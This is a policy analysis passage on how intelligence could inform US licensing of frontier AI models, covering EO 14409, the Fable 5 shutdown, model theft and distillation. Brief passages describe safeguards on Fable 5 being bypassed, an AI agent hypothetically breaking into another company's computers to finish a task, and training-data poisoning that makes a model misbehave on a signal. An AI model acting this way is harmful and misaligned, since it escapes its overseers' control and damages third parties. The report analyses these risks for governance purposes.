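The FCC said that the unclassified evidence was enough by itself and that the classified filing only added further support. The public version of its order leaves eight numbered paragraphs about that filing blank. When China Telecom sued, the D.C. Circuit decided the case on the public record alone, as *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) states repeatedly. The judges read the classified file in private only to check whether it contained anything that might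 help the company, and they found nothing. On the same day, the court dismissed the separate dispute over the surveillance evidence as moot.

China Telecom argued that the danger was "mere speculation", since nobody had shown that it had attacked anyone. The court answered that the FCC did not have to wait for a risk to materialize. The court also held that two rounds of written arguments were a fair enough hearing, because the company did not dispute the most important facts. China Telecom admitted that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, and did not deny that it was technically able to monitor and misroute traffic.

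Those facts made this an easy case to argue in public. Secret reporting may have persuaded officials to pursue the company, but they could justify the result without it. They would have had more trouble publicly justifying the same result for a privately owned carrier whose only link to a foreign intelligence service appeared in intercepted messages.

A second carrier, China Unicom (Americas), argued that the Communications Act did not let the FCC revoke its certificates. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), reasoning that the power to issue certificates implies the power to revoke them. Congress could spare an AI licensing body a similar lawsuit by writing the power to revoke licenses into the statute.

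The case also exposed a weakness in assessing companies when they apply. China Telecom's parent received its authorization two months before the attacks of September 11, 2001. After the attacks, the government worried mainly about terrorism, and only later about Chinese hacking. The company kept its licenses throughout, for about 20 years. When the FCC revoked them, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited a Senate finding that the government did too little to watch for new threats after issuing a license. She said the FCC was working with other agencies on periodic reviews.

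### The design basis threat

The NRC worries mainly about terrorists who might attack a reactor to release radioactive material, since a nuclear plant's owner is rarely the security problem. It can't know who the attackers will be, so it writes a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. The description covers their number, training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and whether an employee helps them. The NRC wrote the first one in the late 1970s.

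The NRC's threat assessment staff recommend changes based on reports and secure databases from the intelligence agencies, since the NRC does not collect intelligence itself. The NRC's commissioners then decide by majority vote. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the staff first screened out capabilities that a foreign military was more likely to have than a terrorist group. For the rest, they asked who had used a weapon or tactic, how often, against what kind of target, and whether the country was stable or in a civil war. A rocket attack on a guarded building in a peaceful country would count for more than one on an undefended building in a war zone.

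The staff had little evidence to work with, because most terrorist attacks had happened abroad and intelligence about nuclear plants in particular was very limited. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells worldwide and rejected a larger number partly because a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it attacked. Intelligence officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the staff's figure, but stressed how uncertain it was.

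In 2006 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported to the commissioners on the threat every six months. They now report once a year, in what the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page calls the annual threat environment review. The NRC revises its description of the threat much less often. By 2006 it had done so only twice, once after a truck bombing and a plant intrusion in 1993 and once after the attacks of September 11.

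The public sees only a general version of the threat description, which mentions "several" well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons. Plant owners receive the details under rules that forbid sharing them. They need the details because the NRC must approve a plan for defending the plant before letting it operate. The NRC then tests the defenses with mock attacks, in which a trained team tries to reach vital equipment using the numbers and weapons in the description.

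Between revisions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends licensees advisories about particular threats. Its *Information Assessment Team Advisories* for 2007 included one that passed on the intelligence community's judgment of a "heightened threat environment" and another about a vague threat to an unnamed nuclear facility in Ohio. The NRC withholds some advisories from the public, including one it sent to all operating power reactors in November 2018.

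### What happened when the industry commented

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft of the new threat description to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. The agency was in a hurry after September 11, so its threat assessment staff collected comments while they were still analyzing the intelligence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to several items. GAO compared the draft with the staff's final recommendations and the commissioners' April 2003 decision.

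| Item | Industry's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Too unlikely, and some plants lacked the land to keep trucks far enough away | Cut to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several | Removed two more |
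| Violent insider | No cost-effective defense | Kept | Kept, but said that screening employees could reduce the likelihood |

NRC officials said that the staff had changed their minds because of further analysis, not the objections. GAO found that the process had created "the appearance" that the changes reflected what the industry considered reasonable to defend against, but it did not claim that the industry had dictated the result. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, who led the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further and called the findings "shocking" evidence of inappropriate influence.

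The change to the vehicle bomb is the hardest to explain by intelligence alone, since the staff settled on exactly the size the industry had proposed. They gave one reason based on the threat, that terrorists had rarely used bigger bombs, and another based on cost, that including a bigger bomb would not be reasonable or practical. The Department of Energy, which guards its own nuclear sites, used similar intelligence but included weapons that the NRC had left out.

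The commissioners were entitled to weigh cost, and GAO agreed that they could decide what a private guard force should reasonably have to face, but criticized them for having no stated criteria. The staff had found strong evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarizing the commissioners' changes gave no reason for removing either weapon.

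GAO recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria, and it later marked both recommendations as implemented. According to GAO, the threat staff now give senior managers an initial assessment before they deal with outside comments, and another branch evaluates those comments first. GAO gave less evidence for the change in criteria. It cited a 2007 rule clarifying that plants need not defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, but its explanation mentions no test for how much cost is too much. The same rule added cyberattacks and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, multiple coordinated groups of attackers.

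The argument about cost returned in June 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) says the changes would reduce the regulatory burden while still providing reasonable assurance of security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replied that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money.

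### Which approach fits an AI model that anyone may use?

Suppose an American company with only American investors applied for a license to offer a new model to anyone with an email address. An assessment of the applicant, like the one the Director writes for telecommunications licenses, would find no foreign owner and probably no threat. The people likely to misuse the model would be among its future customers, whom nobody could identify when the company applied.

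The NRC's approach fits this situation better because it describes what attackers can do and doesn't require identifying them. For an AI model, the description might specify a criminal group with five good programmers, a hundred stolen accounts and three months to get around the safeguards. Officials could hire a team to play that group, much as the NRC stages mock attacks. The description would already exist when a company applied, so the license would not have to wait for a new analysis. The government could also share it with developers more easily than a report on a particular plot, since a list of capabilities need not reveal who supplied the information. Nuclear plant owners know in some detail what their guards must be able to stop, whereas China Telecom never saw the classified case against it.

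An assessment of the applicant would still matter in some cases, for example if a foreign state had invested in the developer or the developer planned to give a copy of the model to a partner abroad. It can also capture facts about one company that a general description would miss. But it provides little information about the public, and it can go out of date unless somebody reopens it.

A standing threat description also goes out of date. The NRC issued its revised description 19 months after September 11 and gave plants until October 2004, more than three years after the attacks, to put new defenses in place. It had ordered other security improvements in the meantime, and guard towers take time to build. But an AI developer might release several new models in three years. When one description binds a whole industry, every company also has a reason to argue for a weaker one, as the dispute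 over the vehicle bomb suggests.

The NRC also leaves out the strongest attackers. Since 1967 its rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision officials wrote with Cuba in mind. This exclusion makes sense for a reactor because the armed forces can deal with a foreign military. But a foreign intelligence service could use an AI model through an ordinary-looking account, and the developer might be the only one able to notice. An AI version of the description that left out foreign governments would omit some of the users officials fear most.

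The comparison between reactors and AI models is weakest on attackers' abilities. Building a reactor does not make terrorists better at attacking it, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can describe them without knowing much about the plant. But an unskilled criminal might learn from a new AI model how to do things that only experts could do before. Analysts would then have to revise their description of that criminal for each major model before the regulator could license it.

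## What intelligence already reaches US decisions on frontier AI?

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, plays a leading role in the federal review of new AI models. Its job is to measure how well a model can hack. No published rule requires the NSA or the Director of National Intelligence to tell the reviewers who might misuse the model.

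### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. A preview version had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order's review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not catch a model that was harmless to computers but could help someone make a biological weapon.

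The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defense agency, CISA). They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

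The departments had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and others.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners get it. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1, for example, officials could start testing it on August 2, and ordinary customers might not get it until October.

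The length of the review was in dispute until shortly before Trump signed the executive order. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The President gave up little with that clause because, as Just Security pointed out, he could not have created a licensing system without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress.

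The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists four problems with a voluntary review. A major developer might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. Also, if federal computers hold sensitive details of many companies' models, they become a target for the hackers the review is meant to stop.

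### Where the Director and the adversaries are missing

The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. The three departments must coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so they may invite the Director to contribute but don't have to. The current Director, Jay Clayton, can give his views on the threshold because he is also the acting national cyber director, whom the NSA must consult about it. But the cyber director's job is a policy post, so the consultation does not oblige him to produce an intelligence assessment.

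The order mentions adversaries only in its opening statement of policy, which promises to protect American intellectual property from theft. It does not require anyone to find out which foreign states or criminals want a particular model. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution usually comes after the harm is done. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Learning of a flaw helps a power company fix it, regardless of who might attack.

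The order calls for capability evaluations but not threat intelligence reports, and the NSA could supply both. For example, while its testers measured how well a new model broke into simulated power grid control rooms, its analysts might be reading intercepted messages in which a foreign military unit discussed buying accounts with the model's developer to attack a real grid.

Intelligence may still influence the threshold indirectly. To decide how much hacking ability is dangerous, the NSA's director would want to know what foreign services can already do without the model. A model that finds simple flaws adds little to the danger from a foreign service that already has better tools, though it might still help an amateur. The benchmarks are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA reasons this way.

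### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two Anthropic models by other means. Fable 5 was already public, while its counterpart, Mythos 5, was kept for restricted use. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export.

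Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

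The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same work and that cyber defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

The government cited national security but, as the Atlantic Council noted, disclosed no specific threat publicly. The known evidence came from a private company and concerned the model's defenses. In CFIUS terms it was evidence of vulnerability, like finding that anyone on the lens factory's engineering staff could open the design files. It did not identify anyone trying to exploit the weakness.

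The order also applied to all foreigners, so an accountant in Toronto lost access along with any hacker working for a hostile army. Intelligence about such hackers might have supported a narrower response, such as closing a few accounts, or it might equally have shown that a foreign service was already using the trick and that officials were right to hurry. Officials may have had such intelligence and kept it secret, but nothing they have released shows that they did.

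The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic make Mythos 5 available again to selected government organizations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

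Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations. Reports of malicious activity could give officials useful information about attackers, but unlike a CFIUS threat assessment, they would come from the company rather than the government. The terms the Atlantic Council described include no promise by the government to warn Anthropic in return.

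OpenAI faced a similar request while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, and complied on June 26 by releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted these customers, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Officials may therefore have approved each customer or just received a list. OpenAI added that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

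The restriction lasted less than two weeks. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Published accounts of the request to OpenAI mention the models' capabilities but no particular group planning to misuse them.

### Why critics call it licensing

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning research group, argued on June 26 that the supposedly voluntary program was involuntary. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and saw the action against Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

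The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made a similar case from the left. It argued that no single step amounted to a license, but that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline, and a company in that position might reasonably treat a request as an order.

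The argument is strongest for Anthropic, because Commerce imposed a license requirement on exports of the company's models. It is weaker for OpenAI, which consented, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objected mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any check by the courts or Congress.

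Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that if the government helps choose trusted partners, the administration could use that power against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon at the time. RANE raised the concern that the restrictions would slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Intelligence on how close Chinese models are to American ones could help settle whether they would.

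A formal licensing system could address some of these complaints, because it would normally have a published standard, a deadline and a written decision that the applicant could appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate without these safeguards.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official confirmed only that the framework existed and that the White House would discuss it with industry on August 4 (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

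The secrecy puts some companies at a disadvantage. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read it, while open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had largely been left out of the preview. A small developer would struggle to prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors had seen.

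The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House has not published a list of developers that have used it. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with the government in June, before the framework was complete, so those dealings do not show how it works.

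Much of the framework could be public without helping an attacker. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compared it with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government has published how powerful a product must be for those controls to apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She argued that officials could similarly publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

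De Mooy's five questions cover which models count, how long a review can last, who chooses the early users, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She noted that roughly 100 organizations already had early access to models but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. None of the questions covers whether officials know who might misuse a model, though the answer would affect several of the others. For example, a developer can't argue effectively against a delay if it hasn't been told that the reason is an intelligence report.

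### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the government's main civilian team for testing AI models, but it has no power to stop a release. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release.

The center was designed to work with intelligence agencies. In November 2024 it set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, whose members included the NSA and the Department of Energy's laboratories. When Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he told it to work on evaluation methods with the intelligence community and others. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and look for possible "malign foreign influence" from their use.

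These links mostly concern testing. An NSA expert might help the center write a harder hacking test, or the center might examine a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses. Neither task requires the intelligence agencies to tell the center who is trying to misuse an American model. They may do so informally, but no published procedure requires them to give the center a threat assessment by a fixed date, as CFIUS law requires for the Committee.

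The center's position weakened in 2026. The May draft of Trump's order left the Commerce Department out of the consultations, and the signed version added it only as an adviser, through NIST. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models days after Trump signed. The Atlantic Council reported in July that the center was also underfunded and had no confirmed director.

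The Atlantic Council's article proposed putting the center in charge instead. The center would test models, and CISA would supply threat data. The export control bureau could restrict a model only after the center issued a written finding. In an emergency, the government would have 48 hours to send the commerce and intelligence committees of Congress written evidence of broad, ongoing harm. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

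The article's idea of written findings comes partly from foreign investment law, but the article does not copy the Director's role in CFIUS. CISA sees many attacks on American networks, but it is not an intelligence agency and does not run spies abroad. It might notice that somebody was using AI to attack water companies but still need the NSA or CIA to find out that a foreign ministry was paying for the attacks.

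### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, came closer to connecting threats with testing, but it did not require a threat assessment before a company released a model. It made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. It also required the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to help review whether intelligence priorities gave enough attention to foreign threats against American AI.

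On June 5, 2026, three days after the executive order, Trump replaced that memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Most of the new memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, but two provisions concern threats.

The Director must prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. This would include, for example, a Chinese laboratory's model that could design better missiles. The provision is about other countries' technology and policies. It does not directly mention foreigners who misuse American models, but it could also produce reporting on them because it covers foreign "applications and uses" of AI.

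Under the other provision, the Director, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Energy had 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, and help with vetting employees. The partnerships are meant to protect models from theft, including by rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers. A company might learn, for example, that a foreign intelligence service was trying to bribe one of its engineers. But the memorandum does not tie any of this to a decision about releasing a model, and the agencies may choose what to share.

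The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. The annex may contain duties that the public version leaves out.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered proposals to give intelligence a more regular place in decisions about AI. The most relevant is the Senate's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved in May by 14 votes to 3 (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains the provisions.

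| Section | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 606 | Create an intelligence community counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department |
| 701 | Start a three-year NSA pilot program to share intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers |
| 704 | Have the NSA's AI Security Center offer outside researchers a place to test models, including before deployment |
| 709 | Require the Director to analyze the risks before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology |

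Section 709 resembles the CFIUS arrangement most closely, because the Director's analysis would be due at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a license. According to IANS's *Ukraine intelligence support stays in focus in US Senate bill*, the analysis would have to examine the receiving country's export controls, its ties to adversaries such as China and Russia, and the risk that the technology would be passed on. The Director would also have to write an analysis before the government signed an AI agreement with another country.

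The analysis would go to the President and the congressional intelligence committees. The committee's summary does not list the Commerce Department as a recipient, although the Secretary of Commerce grants the license. Congress would receive the analysis before the decision, whereas in CFIUS reviews it receives the threat assessment only after the case closes. Members could therefore object in time to change the outcome.

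Section 709 would not apply to an American company releasing a model to American customers. It might have applied to Fable 5 if the Commerce Department had granted Anthropic a license to serve foreign users. The 90-day wait would then have lasted five times as long as the controls, which ended after 18 days. The department instead dropped the license requirement, a step the summary of section 709 does not mention.

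Section 606 could matter more in everyday work. The Commerce Department houses the export control bureau and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but has no unit in the intelligence community, so its officials have to request secret reporting from elsewhere. A counterintelligence office there could show them that reporting, though its main task would presumably be to protect the department from foreign spies.

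The House intelligence committee approved its own bill in July. The bill would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law, expand the center and strengthen the sharing of information on AI threats across the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). It would also give the Director a chief AI officer, who would work mostly on the agencies' own use of AI. In recent years, the two chambers have often settled their differences over the intelligence bill and then passed it as part of the annual defense authorization act.

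Section 609 of the Senate bill would also narrow what the Director covers by limiting the legal definition of "national intelligence" to foreign threats. If an American gang planned to use a new model to rob American banks, the Director's analysts would probably have to leave the case to the FBI's criminal investigators. An AI licensing body that relied only on the Director for warnings might then not learn of the plan.

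## What can intelligence say about the release of an AI model?

A body that licensed frontier models would need answers to several questions before approving a release. Intelligence agencies would know a lot about some of them and almost nothing about others.

| Question | Who probably knows most | What others could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who is trying to steal the model? | Intelligence agencies | Developers notice break-ins and fake accounts |
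| Which hostile states and groups want AI's help with an attack? | Intelligence agencies | Developers see attempts on their own models |
| How soon will rivals have an equal model? | Agencies for secret models, evaluators for public ones | Companies know how long their own models took to build |
| What can the model do? | Developers and evaluators | Agencies know what some attackers can do without it |
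| How do people abuse their accounts? | Developers | Agencies may know who is behind an account |
| Will the model act against its developer's intentions? | Developers and evaluators | Agencies could add very little |

### Theft of models

A thief would gain most by copying a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off. To steal the weights, a foreign intelligence service would probably have to break into the developer's network or recruit an employee. American agencies that intercepted the service's messages might learn of the plan before the developer did.

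Intelligence agencies may also miss a lot. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The company used the room to discuss research, product plans and its dealings with government, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton cited the case as evidence of "the lengths that people will go", but did not call it state-sponsored. Prosecutors accused the man of illegal eavesdropping, not espionage, and nobody has publicly established a link to a foreign service, according to VOV's *Mỹ cảnh báo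 nguy cơ gián điệp trong cuộc đua*. A company's security staff can find a recorder, but intelligence agencies are better placed to find out whether the recordings were meant for a foreign government.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it is a normal technique when the model's owner agrees to it. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign groups based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He also committed the government to sharing information about the campaigns, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would require the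 government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The most detailed public evidence has come from developers. Kratsios's memo named no companies, but Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders can't check its logs, though the government's warnings are consistent with its claims. Intelligence could add information missing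 from the logs, such as whether officials in Beijing had ordered the copying.

Refusing to license a release would not stop spies from stealing the weights, because the weights exist before the release. So a warning that spies had recruited an engineer would matter more for the security conditions in a license than for the decision to grant it. Distillation requires access to the model, so a warning about it would matter for deciding who should get access. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

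### Who wants AI's help with an attack?

The intelligence agencies publish an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, presented this year's to the Senate in March. She said that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to break into American networks, and that AI would probably accelerate the threat. She called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to overtake the United States by 2030.

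AI featured much more in the 2026 assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), but the 2026 assessment hardly mentioned AI's use in disinformation and election interference. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the assessment understated cyber risks. For a licensing decision, the larger problem is that its judgments are so general. Iran would be interested in hacking American networks whichever model a developer proposed to release, so that judgment would give officials no reason to treat one model differently from another. Classified assessments may be more specific.

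Gabbard gave one concrete example of AI-assisted hacking. In August 2025, she said, attackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. That same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. This is probably the same case, which would mean the agencies took their main public example of AI misuse from a developer. Defense One described the operation Gabbard cited as China-run, but her written statement named no country.

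Developers have also caught state-backed hackers. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By the time a developer detects such a group, the group is already using a model. Intelligence agencies might learn of its plans earlier, from a message about buying accounts or an order to attack a particular power company.

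Agencies may also be able to discover intentions that a developer can't. In May 2026 Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The same research could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic said it was not claiming the scientists meant harm.

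Even the scientists in a weapons program may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If such a program existed today, a complete record of a researcher's conversations with Claude might show only sincere talk about vaccines, while an informant close to the head of the program could reveal much more.

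### How soon will rivals catch up?

Refusing a license does less good if attackers can soon download an equally capable model elsewhere. The Cipher Brief (2026) cited estimates that China's openly available models were three to seven months behind the best American ones. Anyone can test a public model, so intelligence adds little to such estimates. But Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a security company, told the outlet that China also operates non-public models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

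American agencies could look for those models and for the chips that rivals need to train new ones. Clayton confirmed to CNN that China had obtained advanced chips despite export controls, according to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says*. He based this on "the facts alleged in the indictment", a public court document, and did not say which type of chips China had obtained, who had them or how many there were. A licensing body would want to know the number, because a few hundred smuggled chips would hardly change a rival's schedule, but a hundred thousand might bring its next model forward by months.

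A good source can reveal what chips and models a rival is hiding, but may not be able to say when the rival will make its next breakthrough, because even the rival's own engineers may not know whether the next training run will work. An intelligence estimate of that date would be a forecast, and it could be badly wrong even if every source told the truth.

### What developers can see

Developers can watch how people use their models. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, and about two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The company also tracked a hacking group it linked to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt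 it until it went undetected.

An AI developer sometimes learns things that intelligence agencies have traditionally had to discover for themselves. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Within hours of a test launch that apparently failed, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. In the past, investigators have pieced together information about such programs from recovered wreckage and public sources. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with partners in government and industry.

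A developer's view is also incomplete. The developer sees only activity on its own models, and experienced attackers split their work into small requests that look harmless. It can't see any activity on a model that runs entirely on someone else's computers. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the finished system used a local model, so banning the consultant did not affect it.

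The published cases also can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones and said they were not typical. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. The safeguards on those models may work, few attackers may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some of the misuse.

AI has made it harder to identify attackers by their skill. Anthropic says that individuals now run hacking campaigns that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier, so sophisticated work no longer suggests that a state is responsible. This makes the agencies' other sources more valuable. A developer might see two accounts doing similar things, while the agencies could learn from intercepted messages that one belongs to a foreign army and the other to a teenager.

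Tests are much better evidence of a model's abilities than intelligence is. If a foreign officer boasts that a new model can shut down a power grid, the boast shows what he believes, but an evaluator can test the claim on a simulated grid.

### Models that act against their developer's intentions

Intelligence agencies are good at discovering what people and organizations plan to do. They intercept messages, follow money and recruit informants. These methods don't help much if the danger comes from the model itself. For example, an AI agent might break into another company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Nobody planned the break-in, so there is no plan for an agency to discover. The best evidence is in the developer's tests and its records of what the agent did.

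Gabbard told the Senate that humans must remain in control of AI and of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests. She did not say how likely machines were to act this way. Officials would learn more from incident reports of the kind Clayton wants from companies, because the government would often have no other way to find out what had gone wrong in a developer's test.

The agencies could still help in a few cases. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly added material to a model's training data so that the model would misbehave when it received a signal, the developer might mistake the sabotage for an accident. The NSA might also notice unusual traffic from an AI agent, and would first have to work out whether a person was directing it.

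### One buyer or millions of users

Analysts in a CFIUS case always start with a name. In the case of the Ohio lens maker, they could look up the foreign fund, trace its investors and ask what it did with the last company it bought. When a developer offers a model to the public, analysts have no list of users before the release, and the names on the accounts afterward may be false.

Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, who Anthropic believes probably had links to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage to track one person's movements. If analysts had checked the account holders, they would have investigated people who didn't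 exist. Intercepting this customer's messages might not have led analysts to him either, since he didn't know he was using an American model.

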